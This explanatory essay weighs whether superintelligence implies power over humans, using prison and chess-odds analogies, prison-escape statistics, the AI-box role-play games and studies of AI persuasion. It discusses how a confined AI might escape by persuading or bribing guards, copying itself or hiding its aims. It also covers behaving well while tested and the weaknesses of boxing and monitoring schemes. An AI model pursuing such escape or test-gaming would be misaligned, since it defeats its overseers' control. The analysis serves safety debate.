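# Does superintelligence imply the power to overpower humans? The prison and handicapped-chess analogies

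## What is claimed when people say superintelligence could overpower humans?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind, usually a computer program, that thinks far better than any person. Many people who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will end in catastrophe argue that such a mind could defeat humanity even if humanity began with nearly all the weapons, money and factories. Critics reply that intelligence is only one of the things that decide who wins. Much of the debate relies on two analogies. In one, a brilliant prisoner is held by much less intelligent guards. In the other, a chess program that no human can beat starts the game without some of its pieces. Both analogies concern only ability, and a system that could defeat people might not want to.

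### Intelligence and power

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes it as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*). A chess engine outplays every living person but isn't superintelligent by this definition, because chess is a single domain.

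An AI system may not need to be better than humans at everything to be dangerous. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that an AI could take over the world even if it had blind spots like Stockfish's. Stockfish is one of the strongest chess engines and easily beats any human, yet it misjudges some positions that a person who has just learnt the rules can read correctly.

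Power is the ability to bring about outcomes against the resistance of others, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not mention it. A program could meet that definition while running on a computer with no network connection, where its only reader can switch it off at any moment. It would have almost no power, far less than a mediocre general with an army. Such a program has a structural disadvantage, which is a weaker starting position for reasons other than skill, such as fewer resources, less freedom, or dependence on the opponent. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal describes the kind that matters most here. If people discover a hostile AI early, it may face all the world's militaries while still relying on humans for electricity and servers.

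Some writers include success in the meaning of "intelligence". In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, complain that English has no good term for the trait they have in mind. They describe an intelligent character as one who does powerful cognitive work and "tends to actually succeed at their objectives". On this usage, the claim that a vastly more intelligent system would defeat humanity is close to true by definition, since a system that lost would not have been so intelligent after all. That makes the claim harder to refute but less informative. Nobody could call a machine superintelligent on the strength of its reasoning alone, because they would first have to know that it could get its way from wherever it started, which is the point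 in dispute. It is better to use "intelligence" for quality of thinking and "power" for getting one's way, so that the inference from intelligence to power can turn out to be false.

### The argument in premises

Malo Bourgon, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made that step in a few sentences on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Bourgon imagined someone who had a system as far above people as people are above ants. Such a system would allow its owner to develop technologies that are hard to imagine now and to do things at a scale that nobody can manage today. In principle, Bourgon said, the owner would probably have a decisive advantage over every other actor in the world. The argument for catastrophe gives that advantage to the system itself. With the missing steps put back, it runs roughly like this:

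1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. It comes into conflict with people, over something that both sides cannot have.
3. It starts that conflict with a structural disadvantage.
4. Better thinking yields means of winning, such as new technology, better plans, and more success at predicting or deceiving opponents.
5. These gains outweigh the disadvantage, and they arrive before people can use their head start to stop the system.
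6. So the system wins.

Premises 1 and 2 are large claims, but the prison and chess analogies don't help us judge them, so anyone using the analogies has to grant both premises for the sake of argument. Premise 3 is a concession to the critic, because the conclusion would be easier to reach if people had already handed an AI system wealth and control of armies. A modest reading of premise 4 is hard to deny entirely. That leaves premise 5, which compares two quantities that nobody knows how to measure in the same units. Some versions of premise 5 are also much stronger than others, and people often attack one version while their opponents defend another.

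The strong claim is that enough intelligence defeats any starting disadvantage. A single counterexample refutes this, such as a chess position in which one side has only a king. A lone king can never give checkmate, so even the best possible player cannot win from there. A LessWrong commenter under *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* gave tic-tac-toe as another example, since anyone can draw with any AI as long as the game stays confined to the board. A defender of the strong claim will object that a resourceful player might bribe the opponent or tip the table over. But some positions in the physical world are hopeless too. A machine that people smash before it has computed anything loses, however intelligent it would have been. Not everyone who fears superintelligence thinks its abilities would be unlimited. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "more advanced" does not mean omniscient, and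 doubt that even a full superintelligence could work out the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun.

The middle claim is that a superintelligence would overcome the disadvantages a real AI system is likely to have. Refuting it would take facts about actual systems and the people around them, not just a contrived position. Suppose a hostile system, however well it planned, needed five years to do without the humans who run its power stations and chip factories, and those humans could reliably detect the attempt and shut the system down within a month. If that were the normal situation, the middle claim would be false.

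The weak claim is that a superintelligence *might* overcome those disadvantages under some conditions. To refute it, a critic would have to show that a superintelligence could not do so under any conditions. One way would be to show that thinking above the human level makes no difference in any contest for power, just as thinking above a bright child's level makes none at tic-tac-toe. Even titotal, who doubts that intelligence must beat brute strength, does not go nearly that far and grants that intelligence "counts for a lot".

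The strong claim entails the middle one, and the middle one entails the weak one, but the reverse is not true. Finding one situation in which a superintelligence could not overpower humans therefore does not count against the middle claim, and one plausible story of takeover supports only the weak claim.

### How common the argument is

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) gives some idea of how often people reason this way. It uses a team of language models to break down what Lex Fridman Podcast guests said about AI risk into chains of premises and conclusions. The updated study covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026 and contains 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic.

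In six chains, four speakers make the simple inference that a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones, so humans cannot control it, negotiate with it or contest it. In 14 chains, 12 speakers give a fuller version, in which a superintelligence whose goals clash with human welfare gathers resources, competes with humanity and displaces it. Together these make up at most 20 chains, a substantial share of the pessimism but far from all of it. Other guests worried about governments or companies using AI to control whole populations, or about technology in general advancing faster than human wisdom.

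Surprisingly, most of the optimists' replies do not address premise 5. Ten chains rest on the claim that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and six on the claim that a system designed by humans, rather than one that evolved, would have no drive to dominate. Fewer chains address who would win: four rely on human oversight and off switches, three on rival AI systems that hold each other in check, and one on an AI system's inability to survive without human infrastructure. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that guests on one podcast are not a random sample of opinion. Still, in the first version of their study, about 96% of the chains left at least one premise unstated, which helps explain why this debate keeps returning to the same arguments.

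Some people who are not pessimists also accept the step from intelligence to power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert statements into three groups. Believers in the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect its makers to keep control and gain such a large military and economic lead that they can easily neutralise every rival. Both groups assume that superior thinking brings overwhelming power, though they disagree about who will hold it. The dominance doctrine relies less on premise 5, since a superpower that owns a superintelligence does not start from weakness. Only believers in the replacement doctrine reject the step from intelligence to power. They expect AI to take over much human work without letting anyone prevail over everyone else.

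### Why people argue about chess

People who predict that a superintelligence would win are soon asked how it would do so. Yudkowsky answers this kind of question in *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, with a chess example in which he can predict the likely winner without predicting the moves. He imagines a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels of skill apart, so if asked to predict either player's next move, he would look for the best move on the board and give the same answer for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player still has content, because it puts more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won. Similarly, a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend through a strange city can confidently predict that they will arrive, even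 without being able to predict any of the turns.

This argument answers the objection that a forecast of defeat is worthless if the forecaster cannot list the winning moves. If the forecaster could find them all, the opponent would not be much better than the forecaster. But the argument does not show that the superior side wins. Yudkowsky says the airport forecast rests on the friend wanting to get there, planning well enough and knowing the city well enough. It also rests on the friend having a car. Kasparov and Mr. G start with equal armies, so the forecast about their game does not cover a game in which Kasparov is missing half of his. That takes us back to premise 5.

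Robert Miles makes videos about the dangers of AI, and Shapira, in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, introduces him as the most popular teacher of the subject on YouTube. According to titotal, Miles compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought it pointless to discuss the details of the fight because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". That holds for ordinary chess, but titotal replied that an amateur can win if the superior opponent gives up a queen first, and tried this against the chess engine Stockfish. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are on the other side of the argument from titotal, also use handicaps to explain how much better Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, is than other players. Carlsen could give most people a rook and still win, and the wider the gap in skill, the more he would have to give up for an even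 game.

### Piece values, odds and ratings

Chess players roughly value a pawn at 1 point, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9. The king has no point value because losing it ends the game. Each side starts with eight pawns, two knights, two bishops, two rooks and a queen, worth 39 points in total.

In chess, giving "odds" means that the stronger player starts without a particular piece. It is an old way to make lopsided games more even. As a child, titotal played against a much stronger father at queen odds and finally had a chance of winning, though titotal still lost often.

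| Handicap | Stronger player's points | Weaker player's points | Weaker player's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight odds | 36 | 39 | 8% |
| Rook odds | 34 | 39 | 15% |
| Two-bishop odds | 33 | 39 | 18% |
| Queen odds | 30 | 39 | 30% |

For skill there is the Elo rating, a number that rises and falls with a player's results. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives some landmarks: about 1000 for a beginner, 1800 for a strong club player, 2795 for Kasparov when he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue, 2882 for Carlsen at his peak, and more than 3600 for the best engines. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0:

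expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_self) / 400))

A player's expected score is one half against an opponent with the same rating and 1/11 against one rated 400 points higher. Once the gap is large, every further 400 points cuts the expected score to about a tenth. titotal estimates their own rating at about 1100 and gives Stockfish 14 a rating of 3549, a gap of 2449 points. Dividing by 400 gives 6.12, and 10 to that power is about 1.3 million, so titotal's expected score is roughly 1 in 1.3 million per game. Against Carlsen, rated 2853, it would be about 1 in 24,000.

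An expected score counts draws as well as wins, so it is not the chance of winning. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* notes that if Carlsen scored one point against the engine, it would almost certainly come from two draws. The formula is also crude when the rating gap is very wide. titotal thinks Carlsen's true chance is lower than 1 in 1.3 million, about the same as the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code. The formula applies only to games that start level and has no term for a missing queen, so the only way to learn how many rating points a queen is worth is to play games without one.

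## What does the prison analogy show?

A prisoner has a clear structural disadvantage. The guards control the keys, the weapons and the food, and thinking can't change that on the first day. Imagining a superintelligence in a cell therefore tests premise 5, because it isolates the question of whether better thinking can overcome such a disadvantage. People who have tried this thought experiment disagree about whether the superintelligence would escape.

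### Captives who get out

The engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine and use their results. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, called confinement "intrinsically impractical". Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with only a limited data link to masters outside who thought a million times more slowly. Vinge had little doubt that the captive would find a way out within a few years of the captive's own time.

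At that ratio, a year for the captive lasts about 32 seconds for the masters. The captive is faster than they are but no cleverer, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". Such a mind would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it more than 50,000 years to think.

The captive's speed is less useful than it sounds. If a master takes ten seconds to answer a question, the captive waits almost four months, so it can plan at leisure but learns about its guards very slowly. The house setting also matters, because readers who imagine themselves at home will assume they have hands and a toolbox, which a program on a server lacks. Someone who moved as fast as they thought could saw at the door for ten years while only five minutes passed for the masters. Vinge also thought that speculation about superintelligence relied too much on speed, and asked whether a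 thousand years of a dog's life, run very fast, would add up to any human insight.

In *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat imagines a captive that thinks better than humans as well as faster. A program called the Busy Child absorbs a vast amount of human knowledge from the internet before its makers disconnect it, and within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. To illustrate what might follow, Barrat asks the reader to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice that can talk. The prisoner could offer them a cheese torte recipe and plans for a machine that makes the torte from garbage, or money, or longer lives. The best offer may be protection from the cats, who are probably building their own superintelligence, which the mice want to finish theirs before.

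None of this would work on real mice, which can't understand a promise. Barrat had to give the guards language, greed and a feared enemy for the prisoner's promises to work on them. Bribery works only if the guards are intelligent enough to want the bribe but can't see the danger in accepting it.

In Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), the prisoner is the only adult left after a disease has killed everyone else over the age of five. The guards are a group of kindergartners who have locked the adult in a cell and asked for help in making humanity flourish. The adult is willing, but the work goes badly. The children won't let the adult out to show them how to plant food, and they can't follow written instructions until they learn to read. They also refuse to bring power tools into the cell because they can't tell whether the adult could use them to escape.

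Tegmark tells this part of the story to explain why even a helpful captive would want to leave. It also bears on the captive's ability to leave, since captors who want help have to pass things in and out. The adult might break out by force, particularly if five-year-olds built the cell, or talk a child into opening the door. Or the adult might ask for a fishing rod, supposedly for a fishing lesson, and use it to lift the keys from a sleeping guard. According to Tegmark, the jailers haven't anticipated any of these plans.

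In Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who funds research on AI risk, compares the position of a confined superintelligence to "waking up in a prison built by a bunch of blind 5-year-olds". Such a system might understand its constraints better than the people who designed them. When a dinner companion objected that an AI would need a body to take over, Tallinn answered that a person in a basement with an internet connection could do a lot of damage. That is probably true, but a person with an internet connection is hardly confined, and the objector could ask why the captors allowed the connection.

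### Captives who stay in

Ordinary prisons suggest that guards can hold prisoners who are smarter than they are. Many inmates are cleverer than the staff, and inmates often outnumber staff, yet the restraints usually work. Several dull agents can restrain a bright one if they take turns watching and can call for help. Often a wall is enough, and a prisoner can't manipulate a wall. A prisoner who gets over the wall still has to deal with the police, whereas Tegmark's adult would have mostly won by escaping, because everyone outside is a small child.

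Ordinary prisons are weaker evidence than they seem that less intelligent guards can hold a more intelligent captive. The cleverest inmate and the dullest guard are both human, so the gap between them is tiny compared with the gap between a person and a mouse. The guards also rely on the work of the architects, locksmiths and earlier governors who designed the prison, many of whom were at least as clever as anyone inside. In a prison for a superintelligence, every human who worked on the design would be less intelligent than the captive.

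Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, made the gap in intelligence much wider in a talk in Zagreb. In the published text, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), Stephen Hawking wants to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could spend a whole career studying feline behaviour and still be unable to get an unwilling cat inside. Cegłowski expected listeners to object that the example depends on Hawking's disability, and replied that an AI would also begin without a body and would have to get its way by talking. In a second version, the able-bodied Einstein would have to use brute force, and his intelligence wouldn't help. The third example is the Australian soldiers who went after emus with machine guns in the 1930s and failed because the birds scattered. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeats the cat argument almost ten years later.

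Cegłowski also suggested that a very large gap in intelligence might hinder the AI, since it might be no better at thinking like a human than humans are at thinking like cats. Barrat thinks a wider gap only makes escape easier. Experience with animals partly supports both views, since people can predict mice well enough to trap them but not well enough to talk them into anything.

A few months after the talk, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), which points out that an AI that needed to move a cat could hire someone through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. With an internet connection, it could also trade shares, make phone calls, rent computers and copy its own code onto them. People are also easier to persuade than cats, because they act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. In reply to the emu example,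 the response argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. Humans once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control.

The point about persuasion is good. A cat is a poor stand-in for a human guard because it has no language, and language is the one tool a confined AI would certainly have if its captors wanted answers from it. The point about hiring help is weaker. Hawking has a phone, some money and a town full of people willing to help him against a cat, but an AI in conflict with humanity would have to recruit from the side it was fighting. It might do so by hiding its purpose, but then its success would depend on keeping that purpose hidden as well as on having a connection. The lesson of the rats holds only for a side that survives its early defeats, and captors who caught an AI trying to escape could delete it.

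Cegłowski argues that civilisations are powerful because they pool the intelligence and experience of many people, so a genius working alone can't do much. MIRI calls this the argument from Gilligan's Island, after the television comedy about castaways, and it comes closest to the picture of a lone genius in a cell. MIRI replies that a digital mind needn't be alone. If one server can run an Einstein, a rack of servers can run several villages of Einsteins, and whatever one of them learns can quickly pass to the rest. Barrat similarly imagines the captive making copies of itself that play hundreds of rounds of a war game to find the best way out. Copying answers the objection that the captive works alone, but all the copies are still confined behind the same wall, and at the start the captors decide how many computers they run on.

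### The settings behind the verdicts

| Version | Intelligence gap | Who designed the cell | Do the captors want work? | Guards | What the captive knows of the outside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge's house | Speed only, a million to one | Nobody; it is an ordinary home | Yes, on Drexler's plan | Slow-thinking masters, number not given | A remembered life outside, plus limited data | Gets out |
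| Barrat's mice | Person to mouse | Not stated | They want cheese, wealth and safety from cats | Mice that can converse | Much of human knowledge | Gets out |
| Tegmark's kindergartners | Adult to five-year-old | Perhaps the children | Yes, a great deal | A group of children, one of them asleep | More than the guards do | Gets out |
| Tallinn's prison | Adult to blind five-year-old | The children | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but it may understand the cell better than the builders | Probably gets out |
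| Ordinary prison | Within the human range | Experienced adults | Little that matters | Trained staff, walls and police | A lot, with restricted contact | Usually stays in |
| Hawking's cat | Physicist to cat | Nobody; the cat is free | No; the physicist wants something from the cat | One cat, with no language | A lot about cats | The physicist fails |

The settings in each row favour that row's result, and many of them have nothing to do with intelligence. Changing one setting while keeping the minds the same shows how much the settings matter. Suppose that adults built Tegmark's cell before the disease struck, with a time lock that no child can open and a hatch just wide enough for a bowl of food. The imprisoned adult now gains nothing by charming the guards, because they can't open the door either. The gap in intelligence is as wide as before, but the adult may well be stuck there until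 the lock opens. Conversely, an ordinary inmate, no cleverer than before, could get out the same day if the governor relied on that inmate to maintain the computer that controls the doors.

Differences in physical strength also confuse the comparison. A person is far bigger than a mouse, and an adult could push past a crowd of kindergartners without a plan. Readers who feel certain that these captives would escape may partly be responding to their strength. Cegłowski's choice of Hawking has the opposite effect, because it pits a more intelligent side with no strength against a cat with claws. A fairer test would make Hawking the kindergartners' prisoner. He couldn't force his way out, but his guards would understand what he told them. He might persuade them to release him within an hour, or they might leave and forget to feed him. We can be much less sure that he would escape, even though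 the gap in intelligence is still enormous.

For AI, the most important variable in the analogy is whether the captors want work from the prisoner. If they don't, they can brick up the door and cut every wire, and that cell would be another counterexample to the strong claim. But nobody would pay to build a superintelligence without intending to use it, and every answer that people act on gives the system some influence over the world.

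Vinge saw a similar trade-off in building rules into a machine's mind. Rules strict enough to be effective would make the machine less able than unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the more dangerous designs. Confinement involves much the same trade-off. Popular Science describes a compromise that Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom proposed in 2012, in which people isolate a superintelligence and allow it only to answer questions. Even this system could subtly manipulate the people who consult it. Armstrong therefore suggested limiting the length of conversations and banning questions that might upend the existing world order, but the banned questions may include the ones its owners most want to ask.

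The captors could also keep the captive ignorant. All the captives who escape know a lot about the world outside the cell, and Barrat's can draw on exabytes of human knowledge. A mind that had never read about people would have to work out what its guards wanted from whatever they passed into the cell. Such a mind would be safer, but it could hardly give useful advice on medicine or business. An AI that had learnt from most of what people have written would already know about guards, bribes and locks.

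### The first prison

Defenders of the escape stories respond to the evidence from ordinary prisons by arguing that the first prison for a superintelligence should be compared with the first prison ever built. Today's prisons are the product of centuries in which jailers learnt from each escape and improved security. The first prison for a superintelligence would have no such history.

Nobody in this debate has figures for how well the first prisons worked, and a deep pit with a guard at the top may have worked quite well. The reply is more persuasive as a point about learning. Human jailers could learn from escapes because one escaped prisoner doesn't end a civilisation, but Barrat argues that losing to a superintelligence just once would be enough to do so.

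The builders would have some experience to draw on, since programmers have long walled off one program from another, but much of that experience is of failure. In the Idle Words talk that includes the cat example, Cegłowski complains that people "can't even build a secure webcam" and that crippling errors can go unnoticed for years in heavily audited code. He meant this as a reason to doubt that anyone could build a vastly complex mind that stayed secure as it rewrote itself, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that anyone could securely contain one.

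Sceptics answer that testing can be gradual. Engineers can test a complex system one part at a time, try it on a small scale before they deploy it, and run it in a virtual environment where a failure does little harm. By the time anyone had a superintelligence to confine, earlier versions of the prison would already have held many weaker systems, and the builders would have repaired the holes that those systems found.

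How much this helps depends on how quickly the prisoners improve. Barrat's Busy Child gets 3% more intelligent each time it rewrites its own code. It needs about 234 rewrites to reach a thousand times the human level. To do that in two days, it must finish one roughly every 12 minutes, which doubles its intelligence about every five hours. A prison that safely held the system in the morning would be untested against the more intelligent system it held by evening. If the same climb took ten years, each doubling would take about a year, and the builders could study each generation before they had to hold the next.

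Gradual testing has a second weakness, which slower progress doesn't solve. A captive that wants to leave and knows it is being tested has good reason to behave well until it can't be stopped. A clean record would then show only that no prisoner had yet seen a chance worth taking. One suggested remedy is to make the system completely certain that every situation is a test. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, a probability that starts at exactly 1 never falls, so a system that reasoned this way would never conclude that its real opportunity had come. But the designers would have to keep that one belief fixed in a mind that learns about everything else, much as ten-year-olds might try to keep up a pretence in front of a brilliant and suspicious adult.

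The other answer is that the guards needn't be human. Popular Science cites role-plays in which Yudkowsky, as a boxed AI, talked some human gatekeepers into releasing him, but those games can't tell us much about software gatekeepers, which don't get tired or lonely. If AI improves in small steps, the captors could also set last year's best system to watch this year's. The gap between captive and guard might then be more like the gap between an inmate and a warder than the gap between a person and a mouse.

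But the captive can argue with a guard clever enough to follow its reasoning, and such a guard may be an accomplice if it shares the captive's goals. Simpler guards avoid this problem but can do fewer jobs. A short program can check every line of a formal mathematical proof, and nobody can persuade it to pass a false one, but no such program can tell whether a new drug design or a company plan does only what it appears to do.

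## How often do guards fail, and why?

Prison services count escapes, so anyone can check how often ordinary guards fail to hold their prisoners. The answer depends heavily on what counts as an escape. News reports call prisoners escapees whether they walk away from an open prison or climb over a guarded wall, but only those who climb the wall have overcome security like that in the thought experiments.

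### Walking out and breaking out

The prison service of England and Wales, HMPPS (2026), counts these cases separately. By its definition, prisoners escape if they breach the secure perimeter of a closed prison or get away from the staff escorting them, for example at a court or hospital. Prisoners who leave an open prison, where they have no physical barrier to overcome, "abscond". In the year to March 2026, people left custody early in these ways:

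| Way out | Prisoners | Still at large after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Broke out of a closed prison | 0 | – |
| Got away from an escort | 14 | 4 |
| Absconded from an open prison | 78 | 30 |
| Failed to return from temporary release | 51 | 12 |
| Released by mistake | 192 | Not stated |

The zero in the first row was not unusual. Closed prisons have had no more than four breakouts in any year since 2005. The *Offender Management Statistics Bulletin, England and Wales* (2026) gives a prison population of 87,342, so even four breakouts would be about one for every 22,000 prisoners. Category A prisoners, whose escape would be the most dangerous, have escaped only twice in 29 years.

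Nearly all prisoners who get away do so where a prison has to open its doors, whether on journeys to court, on temporary release, or from open prisons that trust them not to leave. Each kind of loss is still rare (contractors lost 11 prisoners in 589,420 escorted journeys), but a prison that never moved or released anyone would avoid them altogether. The captors of a superintelligence face a similar problem if they want work from it, because they can't use its answers without opening a channel to the outside.

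The largest number in the table is for releases in error. HMPPS counts a release as an error only if neither the prisoner nor anyone else deliberately caused it, as when staff mislay a warrant or miscalculate a sentence. The service frees nearly 15,000 sentenced prisoners a quarter, so very roughly one release in 300 is a mistake. A captive whose guards make mistakes at that rate might get out without planning an escape.

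American figures are higher. *Frequency and Characteristics of Prison Escapes in the United States*, which uses older data, estimates that about 1.4% of prisoners escaped each year and that 88.5% of escapes were from minimum-security facilities. About one prisoner in 620 therefore escaped each year from somewhere more secure. The comparison with England is loose because the years and definitions differ, but the pattern is the same. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Escape Offenses* (2023) cites an earlier finding that most people convicted of federal escape offences had left a non-secure facility or failed to return to one.

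Most escapees don't stay free. The authorities caught more than 92% of the 611 American inmates in a study of 2009 escapes, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. British ministers gave Parliament a similar figure for open prisons. Of the 984 prisoners who absconded in the year from April 1997, 909 were back in custody by the time of the ministers' answer (Hansard, 1999). These rates depend on police, neighbours and border guards all siding with the prison, and on the fugitive having one body and a known face. An escaped program could run in several places at once, so finding one copy wouldn't end the search.

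### Who escapes

If intelligence were what got prisoners out, escapees should be more intelligent than the prisoners who stay, but researchers have rarely checked whether they are. *Literature Review on the Factors Related to Escape from Correctional Institutions*, by Sturrock, Porporino and Johnston, found that escapees tended to be young, to have committed property crimes and to have trouble at home. Many had also escaped before. In one study, 38% of escapees had a history of escape, against 17% of a comparison group. The closest evidence on ability is that escapees in two studies had more schooling than other inmates, but schooling is a crude measure of intelligence.

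*Absconding from Borstals* (Laycock, 1977), a British study, reports on 1,072 young offenders who took personality tests before going to borstals, institutions for training delinquents. The 135 who later ran away did not differ in personality from those who stayed. Earlier work on approved schools, which took younger offenders, had recorded intelligence among many other traits, but the differences Laycock lists between absconders and other children are in previous absconding and court appearances. Absconding seemed to depend more on the institution than on the child. In one period the share of boys who absconded ranged from 10% at some senior schools to 75% at others.

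In a small test in Louisiana in the 1980s, researchers built two models to identify likely escapees. The one that included IQ scores proved inaccurate on a new sample of 50 escapees, while the one without them was useful for screening. The models also differed in other ways, so this does not prove that intelligence is irrelevant to escape.

Clever captives may have an advantage that escape statistics don't capture. The Government of Canada's *Escapes from federal custody, 2017-2018 to 2020-2021* (2023) found that most escapes from federal custody were unplanned and followed some immediate source of stress, so we can learn very little from them about what a patient planner could do. A prisoner clever enough to plan a breakout may also stay put, foreseeing that the police would probably catch them. The statistics count successful escapes, and nobody knows how many able prisoners ever tried.

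### Clinton, 2015

In June 2015, after a great deal of planning, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in Dannemora, New York. The search for them lasted three weeks. The state's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, published a report on the escape a year later. According to the extract in WTSP, she called the men "particularly cunning and resourceful" but also held two members of staff responsible, a civilian employee in the prison's tailor shops who had committed crimes to help them and a veteran officer who had acted recklessly.

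Scott also blamed the institution. Associated Press' *Investigation finds major security lapses in prison breakout* reports her findings that staff did not search arriving employees' bags, searched cells badly, counted inmates carelessly at night and supervised inmates and civilian workers poorly. WBFO's *NYS prisons blasted in Inspector General report* (2016) adds that officers did not use the metal detectors regularly. Courthouse News reported that the summary of Scott's findings attributed the escape to "longstanding, systemic failures in management and oversight" by the state's corrections department.

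Both sides of the dispute about superintelligence can use this case. Two prisoners with almost no resources got out of one of the toughest prisons in America because they found staff who would help, as Barrat and Tegmark would predict. But they got past the prison's security largely because staff weren't carrying it out properly. A proper bag search or night count needs no great intelligence, and either might well have stopped them. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *An Alabama Correctional Officer Helped a Murder Suspect Escape* (2022) quotes the criminologist Jeff Mellow calling help from staff "super rare".

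Boredom seems to have caused the lapses at Clinton. Guards who search a thousand bags and find nothing will search the next one less carefully, and a captive who behaves well for long enough can expect human captors to grow careless too. But after security inside the prison had failed, searchers outside still shot Matt dead about 30 miles away and recaptured Sweat alive. The prison system could also learn from the escape, and the Rockefeller Institute's *Ten Years Later* credits Scott's report with major reforms.

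### The AI-box games

People have guarded a superintelligence only in role-play. Around 2002, some people who discussed AI risk thought a dangerous system would be safe in a sealed computer because its keepers could always refuse to release it. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private online chat with anyone who thought so. The other player, called the gatekeeper, could decide in advance never to release the AI and would earn $10 for holding out.

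The two players had to talk for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could resist by arguing, flatly refusing or dropping out of character, but had to keep paying attention. The AI player could promise anything within the story, but real-world promises, including bribes, were against the rules. The gatekeeper had to choose to open the box, so accidents didn't count. Yudkowsky drew up these rules after the second game. Before that, the players had agreed only on secrecy and the minimum time, though he says he followed the later rules for the AI player from the start.

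Yudkowsky won three of his five games as the AI. Nathan Russell played the first gatekeeper, in March 2002, and David McFadzean the second, in July, for $20. Both let the AI out. People then offered far larger stakes, in one case $5,000, and Yudkowsky played three more games. He recounts in Read the Sequences' *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* that he won the first of these, lost the other two, and then stopped because he disliked what losing did to him.

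Nobody outside the games knows what the players wrote. The rules forbid either side to reveal anything except the result unless both agree, and Yudkowsky has said only that he used no special trick. He wanted to stop readers from seeing the winning argument and deciding that it wouldn't have worked on them. That worry is fair, because people are poor judges of what would persuade them. But secrecy also makes the result almost impossible to assess, because readers can't tell whether a gatekeeper was convinced that a real AI should go free or agreed to lose so that the public would take the danger seriously.

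The gatekeepers in the first two of Yudkowsky's five games had claimed that they couldn't imagine anything that would persuade them, and a single release is enough to refute a claim like that. But the games are nearly worthless as an estimate of how often gatekeepers give in, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the players had been a random sample, three releases in five games would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample wasn't random, because Yudkowsky at first accepted only people who favoured boxing and doubted that they could be persuaded, while the later opponents were mostly curious. Another player who took the AI's role years later reported three wins and three losses.

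The money at stake may have affected the results. The one gatekeeper who gave in during the high-stakes games later explained that he had set out to be indifferent to the stakes because he wanted to see how Yudkowsky played. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win. Real guards would have far more at stake than $5,000, which could make them more likely to hold out. But it could also make them more likely to give in, because a real guard might come to believe that opening the box would save lives, while a bet pays the gatekeeper to refuse whatever the AI argues.

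Yudkowsky's wins might understate what a superintelligence could do through text, since he is not one. They might also overstate it, because his gatekeepers knew that they were talking to a man and that letting him out would harm no one. The rules also gave the AI's player control over much of the story, including the results of any tests the gatekeeper wanted to run on the AI's claims.

The most practical objection is that real captors wouldn't give one person both the job of talking to the AI and the sole power to free it, as the rules of the games do. Yudkowsky suggested a version with a committee of gatekeepers but left others to try it. Programmers don't normally rely on someone at a keyboard to keep a program inside its test environment. The person who questions the AI needn't have the power to free it, and may not even know who does. Separating the roles would remove the weakness in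 the games, but whoever decides whether to use the AI or act on its advice would still be open to persuasion.

### How persuasive AI systems are

Since 2025, researchers have used transcripts, control groups and thousands of participants to measure how much AI systems change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 76,977 people talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The study examined what makes a model more persuasive, including whether larger models do better, but left open how the models would compare with skilled human persuaders.

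*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that set up that contest, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. Most conversations in the first experiment took about 15 minutes. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The table shows how many points each kind of human persuader moved people, relative to the control group, and how many more points AI moved them.

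| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

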